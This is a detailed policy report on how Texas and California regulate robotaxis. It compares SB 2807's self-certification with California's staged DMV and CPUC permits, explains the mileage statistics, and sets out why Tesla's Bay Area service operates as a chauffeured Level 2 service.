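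Another advantage is that Tesla could begin unmonitored rides as soon as it thought the cars were ready, and could later enter new Texas cities without waiting for an agency to study its data. Avoiding that delay prevents injuries only if the cars are safer than human drivers. Supporters of SB 2205 claimed in 2017 that automated cars had already proved safer, but an approval process would check whether a particular system is.

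The equal-treatment argument is that Texas should not demand more of automated cars than of other vehicles. This principle is in SB 2807, which forbids state agencies to discriminate against automated vehicles. TxDMV says automated vehicles face the same traffic laws and roadside enforcement as any other vehicle. No Texas agency test-drives a new human-driven model before it goes on sale, either.

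However, this compares the automated car with other vehicles and leaves out the driver. Texas is more lenient with automated drivers than with people seeking a first licence. It tests people before it licenses them to drive, but SB 2807 requires no licence or equivalent test for the automated system that does the driver's work.

An ordinary driving test would not reveal much about an automated system. An examiner can learn something about a person from a half-hour drive because people who can handle common situations can usually cope with many unfamiliar ones. Software may drive perfectly for half an hour and then fail at something a person would find easy. This is a good argument against copying the human driving test, but it does not justify requiring no evidence at all.

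### The case against it

Researchers at the University of Texas want the state to keep checking cars after they enter service. In Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026), Ufuk Topcu, who directs the university's Center for Autonomy, describes a "dynamic" certification that would measure how cars perform over time, including in situations new to them. This would address the weakness of a single test but would be much more demanding for the state, and Topcu's group is still studying how to do it.

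Captain Matt McElearney of the Austin Fire Department told Axios that emergency crews had repeatedly reported cars that failed to recognise hand signals or the stop arms on school buses. A human driver could get a ticket for ignoring either. A company whose cars make such mistakes can still state that they are capable of obeying traffic law, and TxDMV doesn't have to test that claim before approving the application.

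Even a company with long experience running driverless cars can have rare failures that a general statement of capability does not address. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in Houston tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane in March, though Waymo has run cars without drivers for much longer than Tesla has. A mistake like this doesn't show that Waymo's cars are less safe than human drivers overall.

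On 18 June 2025, four days before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, seven Democratic members of the Texas Legislature asked the company to wait until September, when SB 2807 would take effect. Reuters' *Tesla asked to delay robotaxi launch by Democratic Texas lawmakers* (2025) quotes their view that a delay would serve public safety and "building public trust in Tesla's operations". If Tesla didn't wait, they wanted detailed information showing that it would comply with the new law from the first day. Tesla launched the service on 22 June as planned.

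Under SB 2807, a signed statement is enough for approval, but the legislators seem to have expected the law to require more. FOX 7 Austin's *Tesla robotaxi* reported that their letter described a law requiring operators to demonstrate that each car meets the conditions. TTNews' *Democratic Lawmakers Try to Delay Tesla's Robotaxi Rollout* (2025) similarly reported that approval would depend on "sufficient proof" of safety.

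Delaying until September would not have achieved what they wanted, either. The authorization did not become mandatory until the following May, and Tesla probably would not have needed it for its first rides anyway, because every car had a human monitor. Their request for evidence before the launch was more useful, because Texas law did not otherwise require Tesla to produce any.

The Dawn Project, which campaigns against Tesla's driving software, held a demonstration in Austin on 12 June 2025 with a stopped school bus and child-sized mannequins. It said a Tesla running the latest version of FSD drove past the bus and hit a mannequin in all eight runs. The group set up the test itself and used the software that Tesla sells to car owners, so the result may not apply to the robotaxis. Texas did not require an independent test of the robotaxis, which could have settled the question.

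By June 2026, many residents of the state's large cities wanted stricter rules, according to a survey reported in FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). In Austin, 36% of respondents considered automated vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Majorities in all three cities (73% in Austin, 65% in Houston and 60% in Dallas) thought Tesla should not operate its robotaxis until it could show that they were safe. SB 2807 does not require such proof in advance.

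An advocacy group, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, conducted the poll, which covered only three cities. It measured what people believed about the cars, not how safe the cars are. Of the people polled, those in Austin were the most likely to consider automated vehicles safe and also the most likely to oppose Tesla's service, so their objection was probably to Tesla in particular.

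On 25 August 2026, the Texas Senate's transportation committee held a hearing on the state's handling of automated vehicles. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argued in a comment to the committee, *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026), that three months of operation was too little to judge the new system by. It urged the state to make sure it was collecting good data, especially from complaints about cars that had caused or were likely to cause serious injury. Such data could show whether authorized cars were hurting people. To determine whether a test before authorization would have prevented the injuries, the state would also need the results of each company's own testing before it applied, which SB 2807 does not require companies to hand over.

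## California law: permits earned in stages

California requires a permit to operate a car in autonomous mode on a public road, while Texas let companies do so for years without one. The requirement is based on a 2012 statute, according to the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an older edition of the state's regulations. A robotaxi company needs approval from two agencies. The DMV decides whether its cars may drive themselves, and the CPUC decides whether it may carry passengers in them and charge fares.

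Suppose that a start-up called Alder has built a Level 4 car and wants to sell driverless rides in San Francisco with a fleet of 100. These are the permissions it could apply for:

| Permission | Agency | What it allows | Fares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing permit, with a driver | California DMV | Testing on public roads with a trained driver at the wheel | No |
| Driverless testing permit | California DMV | Testing with nobody in the driver's seat, within an approved domain | No |
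| Deployment permit | California DMV | Operation outside a test programme | Only with CPUC permission |
| Drivered pilot | CPUC | Passengers in test cars with a driver | No |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Passengers in test cars without a driver | No |
| Drivered deployment | CPUC | A passenger service with a driver | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | A passenger service without a driver | Yes |

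Alder needs all three California DMV permits, in that order.

### From the first test to an empty driver's seat

Alder applies under the rules that the California DMV adopted on 28 April 2026. The DMV published them as two documents, both titled *Order to Adopt*, one for testing and one for deployment.

Before using public roads, Alder must test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the places where they will drive, and reasonably conclude that they are safe there. It then applies for a permit to test with a driver. The fee for 100 cars is $4,050, a trivial sum for a car company. Alder must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds.

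The test driver must sit in the driver's seat, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately. Alder has to train its drivers and give their names to the department. A driver can't have caused an injury crash in the past three years or have been convicted of drunk driving in the past ten. Alder may test on any public road in California with such a driver aboard, according to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the department's explanation of its first draft.

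Members of the public may ride along during testing, but Alder may not charge them or accept payment from anyone else for the ride. A company doesn't need to charge fares to find out whether its car drives safely. When someone questioned this ban in an earlier round of rulemaking, the California DMV replied in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it regulates the testing of vehicles, not of particular uses for them.

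To apply for a driverless testing permit, Alder must first drive 50,000 autonomous miles with test drivers. Only miles driven by an automated driving system count, so a Level 2 system can't earn any. The miles must also come from testing under the California permit, so a robotaxi company gets no credit for driving in Texas. (Makers of heavy trucks need 500,000 miles, but may drive up to 400,000 of them in other states.)

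In its application, Alder has to report those miles, its collisions, its hard-braking events and any system failures over the past year. Alder must also certify that the system is Level 4 or 5 and define its operational design domain, for example San Francisco's streets at up to 45 mph, day and night, except in heavy fog. The car needs a communication link to remote staff, and Alder must publish a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the car. Alder must also notify San Francisco in writing of where and when it will test, but the city has no veto under the rules.

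If the department approves, Alder can take the driver out. It still can't charge anyone, and it must keep its original testing permit valid because the driverless permit depends on it.

The last California DMV permit is for deployment, which means operating outside a test programme. Alder must drive another 50,000 miles, this time with nobody in the driver's seat, for a total of 100,000. It must fit each car with a recorder that preserves at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside its domain. For a driverless car, the department must give public notice and wait 30 days before approving the application.

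A deployment permit doesn't expire, but it covers only the service Alder described. Alder needs a new approval to enter another area, use a new type of road, raise its top speed by more than 15 mph, change its hours, drop a weather restriction, change the level of automation or add another car model. Each new approval requires at least 25,000 miles of testing. In Texas, a single authorization covers the whole state.

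### The CPUC's separate permissions

A deployment permit would let Alder run its cars without drivers but not sell rides in them. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the CPUC's requirements apply separately and that the April rules did not change them.

Alder first needs the ordinary carrier permit that the CPUC issues to limousine companies and other chauffeured services. To carry the public in automated cars, it also needs a place in one of four programmes. The CPUC created two pilots for free rides in 2018, one for test cars with a driver and one for test cars without. In 2020 it added two deployment programmes, in which companies may charge for rides.

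Each programme requires the matching California DMV permit. Alder could join the driverless pilot once it had its driverless testing permit, and give free rides while it collected its second 50,000 miles. It could join driverless deployment only once it had a DMV driverless deployment permit. The CPUC therefore cannot let a company skip the DMV's stages, and a company that has passed them all can still fail to get permission to charge for rides.

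The two agencies look at different dangers. A passenger in a driverless car may fall ill, leave a door open in traffic, or share the ride with a stranger who harasses them, and few of these problems have much to do with whether the car can drive. For driverless deployment, the CPUC requires a passenger safety plan that explains how the company will handle such situations.

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, reached the last programme before Waymo did. The CPUC issued drivered deployment permits to both companies on 28 February 2022, and approved Cruise for driverless deployment that June.

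### The rules in January 2026

California was still using older rules when Tesla removed its first monitors in Austin. According to a 2026 background paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the state's DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment on 2 April 2018, and the 2026 rules are the most significant update since then.

The older rules had the same three California DMV permits, the same ban on fares during testing and the same $5 million requirement. A company had to test its cars before applying for a driverless testing or deployment permit, but there was no minimum mileage.

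The 2018 rules relied heavily on companies' own certifications. A company seeking to deploy had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). If the car needed no driver, the company also had to certify that it had a communication link to a remote operator. The 2026 rules keep both certifications and also require evidence that the DMV can examine.

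The 50,000-mile threshold did not yet exist in January 2026, so it cannot explain why Tesla's Bay Area cars had drivers then. But any company could have anticipated it, because the California DMV published its first draft in April 2025 and revised versions in December and January.

The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that some of the new rules took effect immediately and others would follow over the coming months.

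| Date | What began |
| --- | --- |
| 28 April 2026 | Mileage thresholds and safety cases for new applications |
| 1 July 2026 | Certification that remote staff will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds |
| About 26 August 2026 (120 days after the rules took effect) | Monthly reports of system failures, and of driverless cars stuck in traffic lanes |

Companies that already had permits did not have to start again, because the thresholds apply to original applications and changes in the service, not to renewals. Testing permits last two years, however, and a company renewing one must now submit a description of its safety case. A company with a deployment permit can keep operating indefinitely without submitting this description, unless it wants to change its service or the department asks for the description.

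### What goes into a safety case

The California DMV defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Unlike a crash record, which shows what has already gone wrong, a safety case is meant to explain why a company believes serious failures will be rare, including failures that have not happened yet.

The argument must cover different ways a car can be dangerous. "Functional safety" concerns faults, such as a brake controller that stops working. "Safety of the intended function" concerns mistakes a car makes when nothing has broken, perhaps because low sun has blinded a camera. A company must also address artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and how it runs its fleet.

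The rules then list 14 areas for the company to describe. Ten of them apply from the first test with a driver:

- the intended use of the system;
- the system's design;
- its integration into the vehicle;
- testing, including how the company looks for dangers it does not yet know about;
- communication between the car and people;
- the company's safety management;
- fleet operation and maintenance;
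- response to incidents;
- what happens after a crash, including data collection;
- cybersecurity.

Four more apply only to driverless testing and deployment: the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with police and firefighters, and misuse by passengers and owners.

Some of these call for specific facts. For remote operations, Alder must state the average and longest communication delays between a car and its remote assistant, and describe how it tested that the service works despite them. If a car waits at a junction for advice and the picture reaches the assistant two seconds late, the gap in traffic that the assistant sees may already have closed. A regulator who reads the safety case can ask what the car does in that situation, whereas a signed statement like the one Texas requires would not reveal the problem.

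The California DMV asks for a comprehensive description of the argument and its supporting evidence, rather than all the evidence, and does not prescribe one technical standard. In its 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons*, which answers comments on the new rules, the department explains that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous, and that no single standard covers all of automated driving. This is reasonable, but an official may be judging a summary written by the company that wants the permit. The department may consult outside experts but does not have to.

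### What 50,000 miles can show

A fleet can quickly cover 50,000 miles, which is more than most people drive in three years. If Alder's 100 cars each drive 100 miles a day, they cover 10,000 miles a day and reach the threshold in five days. The second 50,000 miles takes another five days.

Alder would probably need longer, because it must drive the miles throughout its operational design domain. Five dry days in June would not be enough if Alder wanted permission to drive in the rain. Preparing the application and waiting for an answer would also take far longer than the driving.

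Suppose Alder completes 50,000 miles without a particular kind of event, such as running a red light. The true rate may still be above zero, because Alder may have been lucky. If such events occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). Setting this to 5% gives *rn* = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. So we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

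For 50,000 miles the upper bound is 3/50,000, or about one event per 16,700 miles. Alder's 100 cars could be running six red lights every ten days and still have a 5% chance of passing 50,000 miles without one. The same arithmetic for other rates gives a sense of what the threshold can and cannot catch:

| True rate of the event | Expected number in 50,000 miles | Chance of seeing none |
| --- | --- | --- |
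| One per 1,000 miles | 50 | Practically zero |
| One per 10,000 miles | 5 | 0.7% |
| One per 16,700 miles | 3 | 5% |
| One per 100,000 miles | 0.5 | 61% |
| One per 500,000 miles | 0.1 | 90% |
| One per 83 million miles | 0.0006 | 99.9% |

American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 61% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that the car is safer than a person.

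Deaths are much rarer. The American rate in recent years has been about 1.2 per 100 million miles, or one per 83 million. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than that, Alder would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death. That is 5,000 times the threshold and would take its 100 cars 68 years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but Alder would replace its software many times in that period.

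The threshold is more modest than 250 million miles, which no regulator could sensibly require before the first driverless test. It exposes a system that makes frequent mistakes while a trained driver is still there to correct them. If Alder's drivers had to intervene once every 1,000 miles, they would have about 50 interventions to learn from. A company that had tested only in simulation could not apply.

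The rules require a set number of test miles but no particular level of performance, so the mileage mainly ensures that the California DMV has a record to review. Alder could have 50 system failures in its 50,000 miles and still apply, and the DMV would have to decide what the failures meant.

### When a risk is "unreasonable"

That decision depends on whether the system poses an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The last phrase would cover a car that hits someone and then makes the injury worse by driving on. To get a deployment permit, a company must have tested its system enough to satisfy the California DMV that it poses no such risk. The department may refuse a testing permit if it determines that the cars do pose one. A company that is refused a permit has 60 days to demand a hearing.

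The rules set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" and do not specify whether a robotaxi should be compared with an average human driver, a good one or another robotaxi. The Final Statement of Reasons links the word to the standard NHTSA uses when it investigates defects, although the passage concerns inspection plans for heavy trucks. Under any such standard, some risk is acceptable. The amount depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be and how easily the company could prevent it.

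Suppose Alder's cars stop abruptly in their lane once every 2,000 miles. This is mostly a nuisance on a quiet street with a 25 mph limit, but it could kill someone on a freeway at night. The department might reasonably approve a service on quiet streets and refuse one on freeways, even though the software and the failure rate were the same.

This discretion is the largest difference from Texas, where TxDMV has no discretion over how well the car drives. The difference is still one of degree. The California DMV's Initial Statement of Reasons says the new approach "preserves the self-certification model". Alder tests its own cars, writes its own safety case and certifies that they are safe, and the rules do not require anyone from the state to ride in one.

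The review could be more or less demanding, depending on how the department carries it out. The same document describes both a check of the safety case's "completeness", which sounds like a checklist, and a substantive review of the data that includes discussions with the company about its particular domain.

### Waymo's path

Waymo went through the whole sequence under the older rules. It drove more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals between 2014, when it was still Google's self-driving car project, and 2023.

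| Year | Agency | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | California DMV | Testing with a driver |
| 2018 | California DMV | Driverless testing |
| 2019 | CPUC | Drivered pilot |
| 2021 | California DMV | Deployment, at first with a driver |
| 2022 | CPUC | Drivered deployment |
| 2022 | CPUC | Driverless pilot |
| 2023 | CPUC | Driverless deployment |

The CPUC voted three to one in August 2023 to approve the last step, which let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

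Some of California's permits did not exist when Waymo started. No company could get a driverless testing permit before April 2018, and the CPUC had no programme for paid rides until late 2020. Waymo was also still developing its technology for much of the nine years. The record doesn't show how many of those years it spent waiting for officials and how many it would have needed anyway, so it would be wrong to conclude that the permits themselves take nine years.

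Waymo drove about 13 million miles before the rules set a minimum, roughly 130 times the 100,000 miles they now require. A company as cautious as Waymo would easily meet the new thresholds, so they matter more for a company that wants to remove its drivers early. Even 13 million miles is only about a twentieth of the distance needed to bound the fatality rate.

Other companies have earned some of the permits. Nuro, which then made small delivery vehicles, received California's first deployment permit in 2020, and Mercedes-Benz received one in 2023 for a Level 3 system that it sells to car owners. Zoox and two companies with Chinese parents, Apollo and WeRide, have received permits for driverless testing. A company can hold a deployment permit without running robotaxis, as Mercedes-Benz does with a system whose users still sit in the driver's seat.

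### Objections to the new rules

Companies objected most to the paperwork, and the California DMV gave way on much of it. It dropped a proposal to require individual permits for remote assistants after companies pointed out that assistants only advise the car and do not drive it. Remote drivers still need permits. The department also dropped a requirement to report every material change to a safety case within ten business days, because companies found it unclear which changes were material.

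The department made a more important concession on disengagements, which are instances of a test car leaving autonomous mode. Companies used to report all of them. They argued that the count was a poor measure of safety because it included routine and precautionary takeovers, and the department agreed. Companies now report only takeovers prompted by a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably.

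The old figures did have this weakness, and companies could improve them by telling test drivers to wait longer before intervening. But the new measure leaves more to the company's judgement. If a test driver brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist, someone at Alder must decide whether the system failed or the driver was just being careful. Because those reports are part of the evidence for removing the driver, Alder has an obvious interest in deciding that the system didn't fail.

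The department kept its plan to use outside experts despite companies' worries about their trade secrets. It replied that state law encourages it to consult specialists, who would be bound by confidentiality agreements. It would be hard to argue that a motor vehicle department should assess machine-learning software without help.

Companies can also complain that California's process is much less predictable than Texas's. The California DMV must say within ten business days whether a testing application contains all the required documents, but it has set no deadline for approving one because, it says, every application is different. Alder could drive its 50,000 miles in a week and still not know when it could move to the next permit.

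Other critics think the process tells the public too little. In the earlier round of rulemaking, the AAA motoring clubs said it was unclear what data or criteria the department used to decide on permits, and asked it to explain its decisions. The new rules list the evidence in detail, but readers still can't tell from them how many system failures would be too many.

The strongest opposition is to heavy trucks. The 2026 rules allow driverless trucks weighing 10,001 pounds or more for the first time. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept driverless heavy trucks off California's roads, according to Insurance Journal. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, backed the bill and has since gone to court over the regulations. The department requires trucks to complete 500,000 miles at each stage, ten times the requirement for cars. By the rule of three,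 driving that far without an event lowers the upper bound on the event rate to one per 167,000 miles, which is still far too high to support any conclusion about deaths.

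## Why Tesla's Bay Area service has human drivers

Tesla's Bay Area service operates outside the permit system that Waymo went through. Tesla opened it in July 2025, a few weeks after the Austin service. A Tesla driver sits behind the wheel of every car and uses FSD (Supervised).

Tesla (2025) told the CPUC on 31 October that the service had completed more than 40,000 rides, and that drivers had engaged FSD (Supervised) "at some point in the drive cycle" on almost all of them. A ride would count even if the driver used FSD for only one minute, so the figure doesn't show how much of the driving the software did.

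The drivers take classroom and road training before they carry passengers, and Tesla audits them afterwards. The car also checks that they are paying attention. If a driver doesn't respond to its warnings, FSD (Supervised) switches itself off for the rest of the drive.

Customers must accept Tesla's terms of service in its app before booking. The app also tells them that their ride will use a Level 2 system. A passenger may ask the driver at the start of the trip to drive manually, and Tesla thinks the driver should agree.

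The service's current size is unclear. Musk's figure of 500 cars in January 2026 covered both the Bay Area and Austin. Sina Finance's *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (2026), a machine-written article of 6 December, reports that every Bay Area car still had a human driver and that Tesla was not on the CPUC's list of companies with permits for automated vehicles.

### A limousine company's permit

Tesla carries its Bay Area passengers under a transportation charter-party carrier permit, the ordinary CPUC permit for chauffeured cars. It applied for the permit in November 2024 and received it in March 2025, according to Highways News' *California*. At first Tesla planned only to have its employees drive other employees in company cars. BusinessGhana's *What Tesla can and can’t do in California* reports that Tesla agreed to notify the CPUC when it started carrying the public and did not apply to any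 of the CPUC's programmes for automated vehicles.

Highways News also reports that the permit does not allow a service like Uber or Lyft. Although Tesla's customers also order rides through an app, California law distinguishes the services by who supplies the car. Uber and Lyft have a different permit, for companies that connect passengers with people driving their own cars. Tesla owns its cars and provides the drivers. A charter carrier's rides must be "prearranged", and Tesla treats a booking in its app as meeting that requirement.

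The CPUC said in March 2025 that the permit did not authorise rides in autonomous vehicles. A year later, a podcast host called the Bay Area service a robotaxi in a conversation with Pat Tsen, the CPUC official responsible for transportation policy and enforcement. Tsen replied that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" and compared the permit to a limousine company's, Electrek reported. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026), the person at the wheel is legally the driver, not a safety monitor.

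Tesla describes its legal position in much the same way. On 30 January 2026, Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that it did not have the permits required "to operate autonomous rideshare vehicles in California". Two days earlier, Musk had included the Bay Area cars in his count of robotaxis.

Tsen also said that, to her understanding, Tesla had no permit from the California DMV. That was wrong, or at least imprecise. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) had reported a month earlier that Tesla held the DMV's entry-level permit, which allows testing with a driver, and had not applied for any other. The Bay Area service does not use this permit.

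### Why the cars count as ordinary cars

California can require an autonomous vehicle permit even for a car with a human driver. Waymo needed one for its first test cars, which all had drivers, because the state defines an autonomous vehicle by what its technology can do.

The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, quotes the California DMV's regulations, which define a vehicle as autonomous if its technology has "the capability" of driving without a person's active physical control or monitoring. Under the state's Vehicle Code, which Tesla (2025) quotes in a CPUC filing of 17 November, driver-assistance systems do not make a car autonomous if they cannot drive it "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator".

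FSD (Supervised), as Tesla describes it, falls within the exclusion because it needs a driver to watch the road. A car using it with a licensed driver is therefore an ordinary chauffeured car with driver assistance. Likewise, an Uber driver in San Francisco doesn't need the state's permission to use FSD (Supervised) while carrying a passenger.

As a result, Tesla can charge fares without passing through any of the DMV's stages. It also avoids the CPUC's reporting rules for automated vehicles. Gizmodo's *California Regulator Says Tesla’s Robotaxis Are More Like a Limo* lists some of the data that Waymo has to report and Tesla doesn't, including passenger numbers, miles driven, and each time a car is stuck for more than two minutes. The lack of these reports is one reason outsiders know so little about the size of Tesla's service.

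Airport rules differ too. Sina Finance reports that in October 2025, three months after the service opened, Tesla got permission to serve San José's airport. At that time a company in the CPUC's driverless pilot could not carry passengers to or from any airport, even if the airport agreed. The CPUC's September proposal would lift that ban.

### What would make the miles count

None of these miles count toward a driverless permit, because Tesla drove them with a Level 2 system and outside its testing permit. If its first 40,000 rides averaged more than a mile and a quarter, its cars covered more than 50,000 miles with passengers in about three months, and California now requires 50,000 miles before driverless testing.

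To earn credit for testing, Tesla would first have to declare that the cars' system is an automated driving system at Level 3 or above. It would then have to run the cars under its testing permit, with drivers it had named to the California DMV, and report its miles and system failures. It could not reclassify past rides to count them, because it did not drive those miles as tests.

Reclassifying the cars as autonomous would also make the present service illegal. Tesla's charter permit does not cover rides in autonomous vehicles, even with a driver at the wheel, and the DMV bans fares during testing.

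Tesla could still carry passengers free of charge by joining the CPUC's drivered pilot. The pilot is for companies that hold both a charter permit and a DMV testing permit, and Tesla has held both since March 2025. A new participant must also attest that its fleet has gained experience on California's roads before it carries the public.

But Tesla could collect the miles without giving up its fares, by keeping the paid service as it is and testing a few other cars without passengers. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 50 days. Tesla would have to pay the test drivers, but the DMV would get a record of the system's failures, which it doesn't get from the Bay Area service. Tesla presumably knows how often its Bay Area drivers have to take over, but it doesn't have to tell the state.

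### Level 4 in Austin, Level 2 in San Francisco

Tesla classifies its Austin cars as Level 4 and its Bay Area cars as Level 2, although both may be Model Ys running versions of FSD. The cars could differ in how Tesla uses them, in their software, or only in the level Tesla declares.

For part of 2025, Tesla used its cars in nearly the same way in Austin and the Bay Area, so how it uses them can't be the whole explanation. From September, at least some Austin trips had a monitor in the driver's seat, much like the drivers in the Bay Area. Yet Tesla (2026) told the CPUC in February that it had run "an autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025, though nearly every ride in that period had a monitor.

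The software in the Austin and Bay Area cars probably differs in some ways. Musk has said that the Austin cars use a more advanced version. FSD (Supervised) also switches itself off when the driver stops paying attention, so Tesla must at least have changed that feature for its driverless cars and given them a way to stop safely. Tesla has not published enough to show whether the two versions drive very differently.

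In practice, then, the system's classification depends on Tesla's declaration. SAE International bases a system's level on what its maker designed it to do, and Tesla says it designed FSD (Supervised) to rely on a driver. Tsen also called it "a level two system" and gave no sign that the CPUC had tested this.

One can object that the Bay Area cars are Level 4 prototypes. Musk has said for more than a year that Tesla is months away from a driverless service in California, and SAE International classifies a system intended to be Level 4 as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. If Tesla is using the Bay Area rides to develop a Level 4 system, it arguably should have classified them as tests from the start.

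Tesla can reasonably reply that FSD (Supervised) is a finished product. Owners use it every day, and Tesla tells them they must supervise it. A company may sell a Level 2 product while it develops a Level 4 one, even if the two share most of their code.

The reply would be weaker if Tesla put the Austin software in its Bay Area cars and kept the drivers. California defines an autonomous vehicle by what its technology can do, so on a literal reading those cars would be autonomous whatever Tesla called them. The same could happen gradually as updates make FSD (Supervised) more capable. The definition sets no standard for how reliable a system must be to count as capable of driving without supervision, and a company that wants to keep charging fares has a reason to say that its system isn't yet capable of it.

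In Texas, Tesla has the opposite incentive, because it needs to claim Level 4 to remove the driver and the claim brings few extra duties. Both classifications may be honest, but each also suits Tesla's business in the state where it applies.

### The argument at the CPUC

The CPUC (2025) opened a proceeding on automated passenger services on 28 August 2025 and included driver-assistance systems in its scope. Tesla's competitors used the proceeding to ask for rules on Level 2 rides.

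Lyft, San Francisco International Airport and a carmakers' association supported allowing such rides, and nobody in the main dispute wanted to ban them. Lyft wanted the rides kept out of the CPUC's programmes for automated vehicles. Tesla accepted that the CPUC might require driver training and advance notice to passengers, but it objected to proposals about consent, data and names.

Waymo wanted companies to obtain the passenger's consent before any trip in a car with a Level 2 system. Tesla replied that under SAE International's definitions the driver decides when to engage the system, so a consent rule would be "antithetical" to Level 2. This isn't convincing, because although a passenger who refused would rule out the system for that trip, Tesla already thinks its drivers should respect a request for manual driving. Tesla also argued, more practically, that customers have already agreed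 to its terms in the app, and that asking again could be difficult with passengers who have a disability or speak little English.

Waymo also proposed that companies using Level 2 systems file the same quarterly reports as companies whose automated cars have drivers. Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep Robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) treats Tesla's opposition as an attempt at secrecy and notes how differently Tesla's filings and Musk's public statements describe the system.

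Tesla argued that the reports would burden the CPUC with data "of little value" and might discourage companies from using a technology that prevents crashes. It pointed out that the CPUC can request information about a particular trip, and that NHTSA already collects reports of serious crashes. However, those crash reports don't include the total miles driven, so an outsider can't tell whether Tesla's three reportable incidents by October 2025 were a lot for the distance its cars covered.

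Tesla has a stronger argument about how many people a general rule would affect. It told the CPUC that at least half of registered vehicles may have some kind of driver-assistance system by 2028. Many Uber and Lyft drivers would own such vehicles, and it would be excessive to require quarterly reports because a driver sometimes uses lane centring on the freeway. The CPUC could avoid this by applying the rule only to companies that own their fleets and use the system on nearly every ride, which at present would mostly mean Tesla.

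Both sides also cited a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, which left Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and junctions. The cars had sent remote staff more requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed than the staff could answer in time. Tesla told the CPUC that its cars completed every ride that day because FSD (Supervised) treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it acknowledged that its drivers could take over at any time. The episode shows an advantage of having a driver in the car, but provides little evidence of how Tesla's software would have managed alone.

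### "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving" and "Robotaxi"

Uber asked the CPUC to regulate how companies describe Level 2 rides, so that passengers would not think the cars were autonomous. Waymo went further and proposed banning the words "driverless", "self-driving" and "robotaxi" for such services. Tesla answered that California law already prohibits misleading advertising and that the DMV can enforce the law against carmakers.

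The DMV had already begun a case against Tesla in 2022 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", which Tesla used for systems that a driver had to supervise. In December 2025, a month after Tesla first made its argument to the CPUC, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names were misleading. It threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in California.

By then, Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". By February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and the DMV dropped the threat. The case was about cars for sale, so it did not affect the charter permit or decide whether Tesla may call a ride with a driver a robotaxi.

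This history partly supports Tesla's argument, since the existing law did make the company change its marketing. But the DMV took more than three years to reach a finding, and a CPUC rule on names could settle the question for passengers much sooner. It is also unclear whether a law on vehicle advertisements covers the name of a ride service, though California's general consumer law, which Tesla also cited, does cover services.

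Passengers are unlikely to mistake a Bay Area Tesla for a driverless car, because they can see the driver and Tesla has told them in the app about the Level 2 system. They might still think the driver is only a backup for a car that could drive itself. People who only read about the service may be more easily misled, particularly because Tesla uses the same brand for its driverless cars in Austin. Waymo and Uber have commercial reasons for raising this issue, since Waymo would benefit if "robotaxi" were reserved for services like its own.

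In January 2026, the CPUC asked the companies what rules it should set for words such as "robotaxi". Its proposed decision in September covered airports, suspended permits and other matters, but it included no rule on names or on Level 2 rides and left the proceeding open.

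## What regulators can learn and stop once cars are on the road

Tesla's Bay Area cars count as ordinary cars with drivers, so California's powers over robotaxis don't apply to them. If one runs a red light, the police ticket the driver. The state's enforcement rules apply to companies with permits for automated vehicles, mainly Waymo. In Texas, SB 2807's enforcement rules have applied to both Tesla and Waymo since 28 May 2026.

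### Texas: complaints, notices and time to correct

SB 2807 does not require a company to report its crashes, mileage or system failures to TxDMV. After a collision, the company has much the same duties as a human driver. TxDMV therefore depends largely on other people to report problems. On 2 June, Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced an online complaint process that anyone can use to report a serious concern about a commercial automated vehicle. The police and DPS still enforce traffic law.

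TxDMV can act on a complaint only if it determines that the car is "not in safe operational condition" and endangers the public. The Texas Legislature defined endangering the public as driving that "has resulted in or is likely to result in serious bodily injury". Serious bodily injury means death or a substantial risk of it, permanent disfigurement, or a lasting loss of bodily function. Repeatedly denting doors in car parks wouldn't meet this threshold, but driving the wrong way up a freeway probably would, even if the car hadn't hurt anyone yet.

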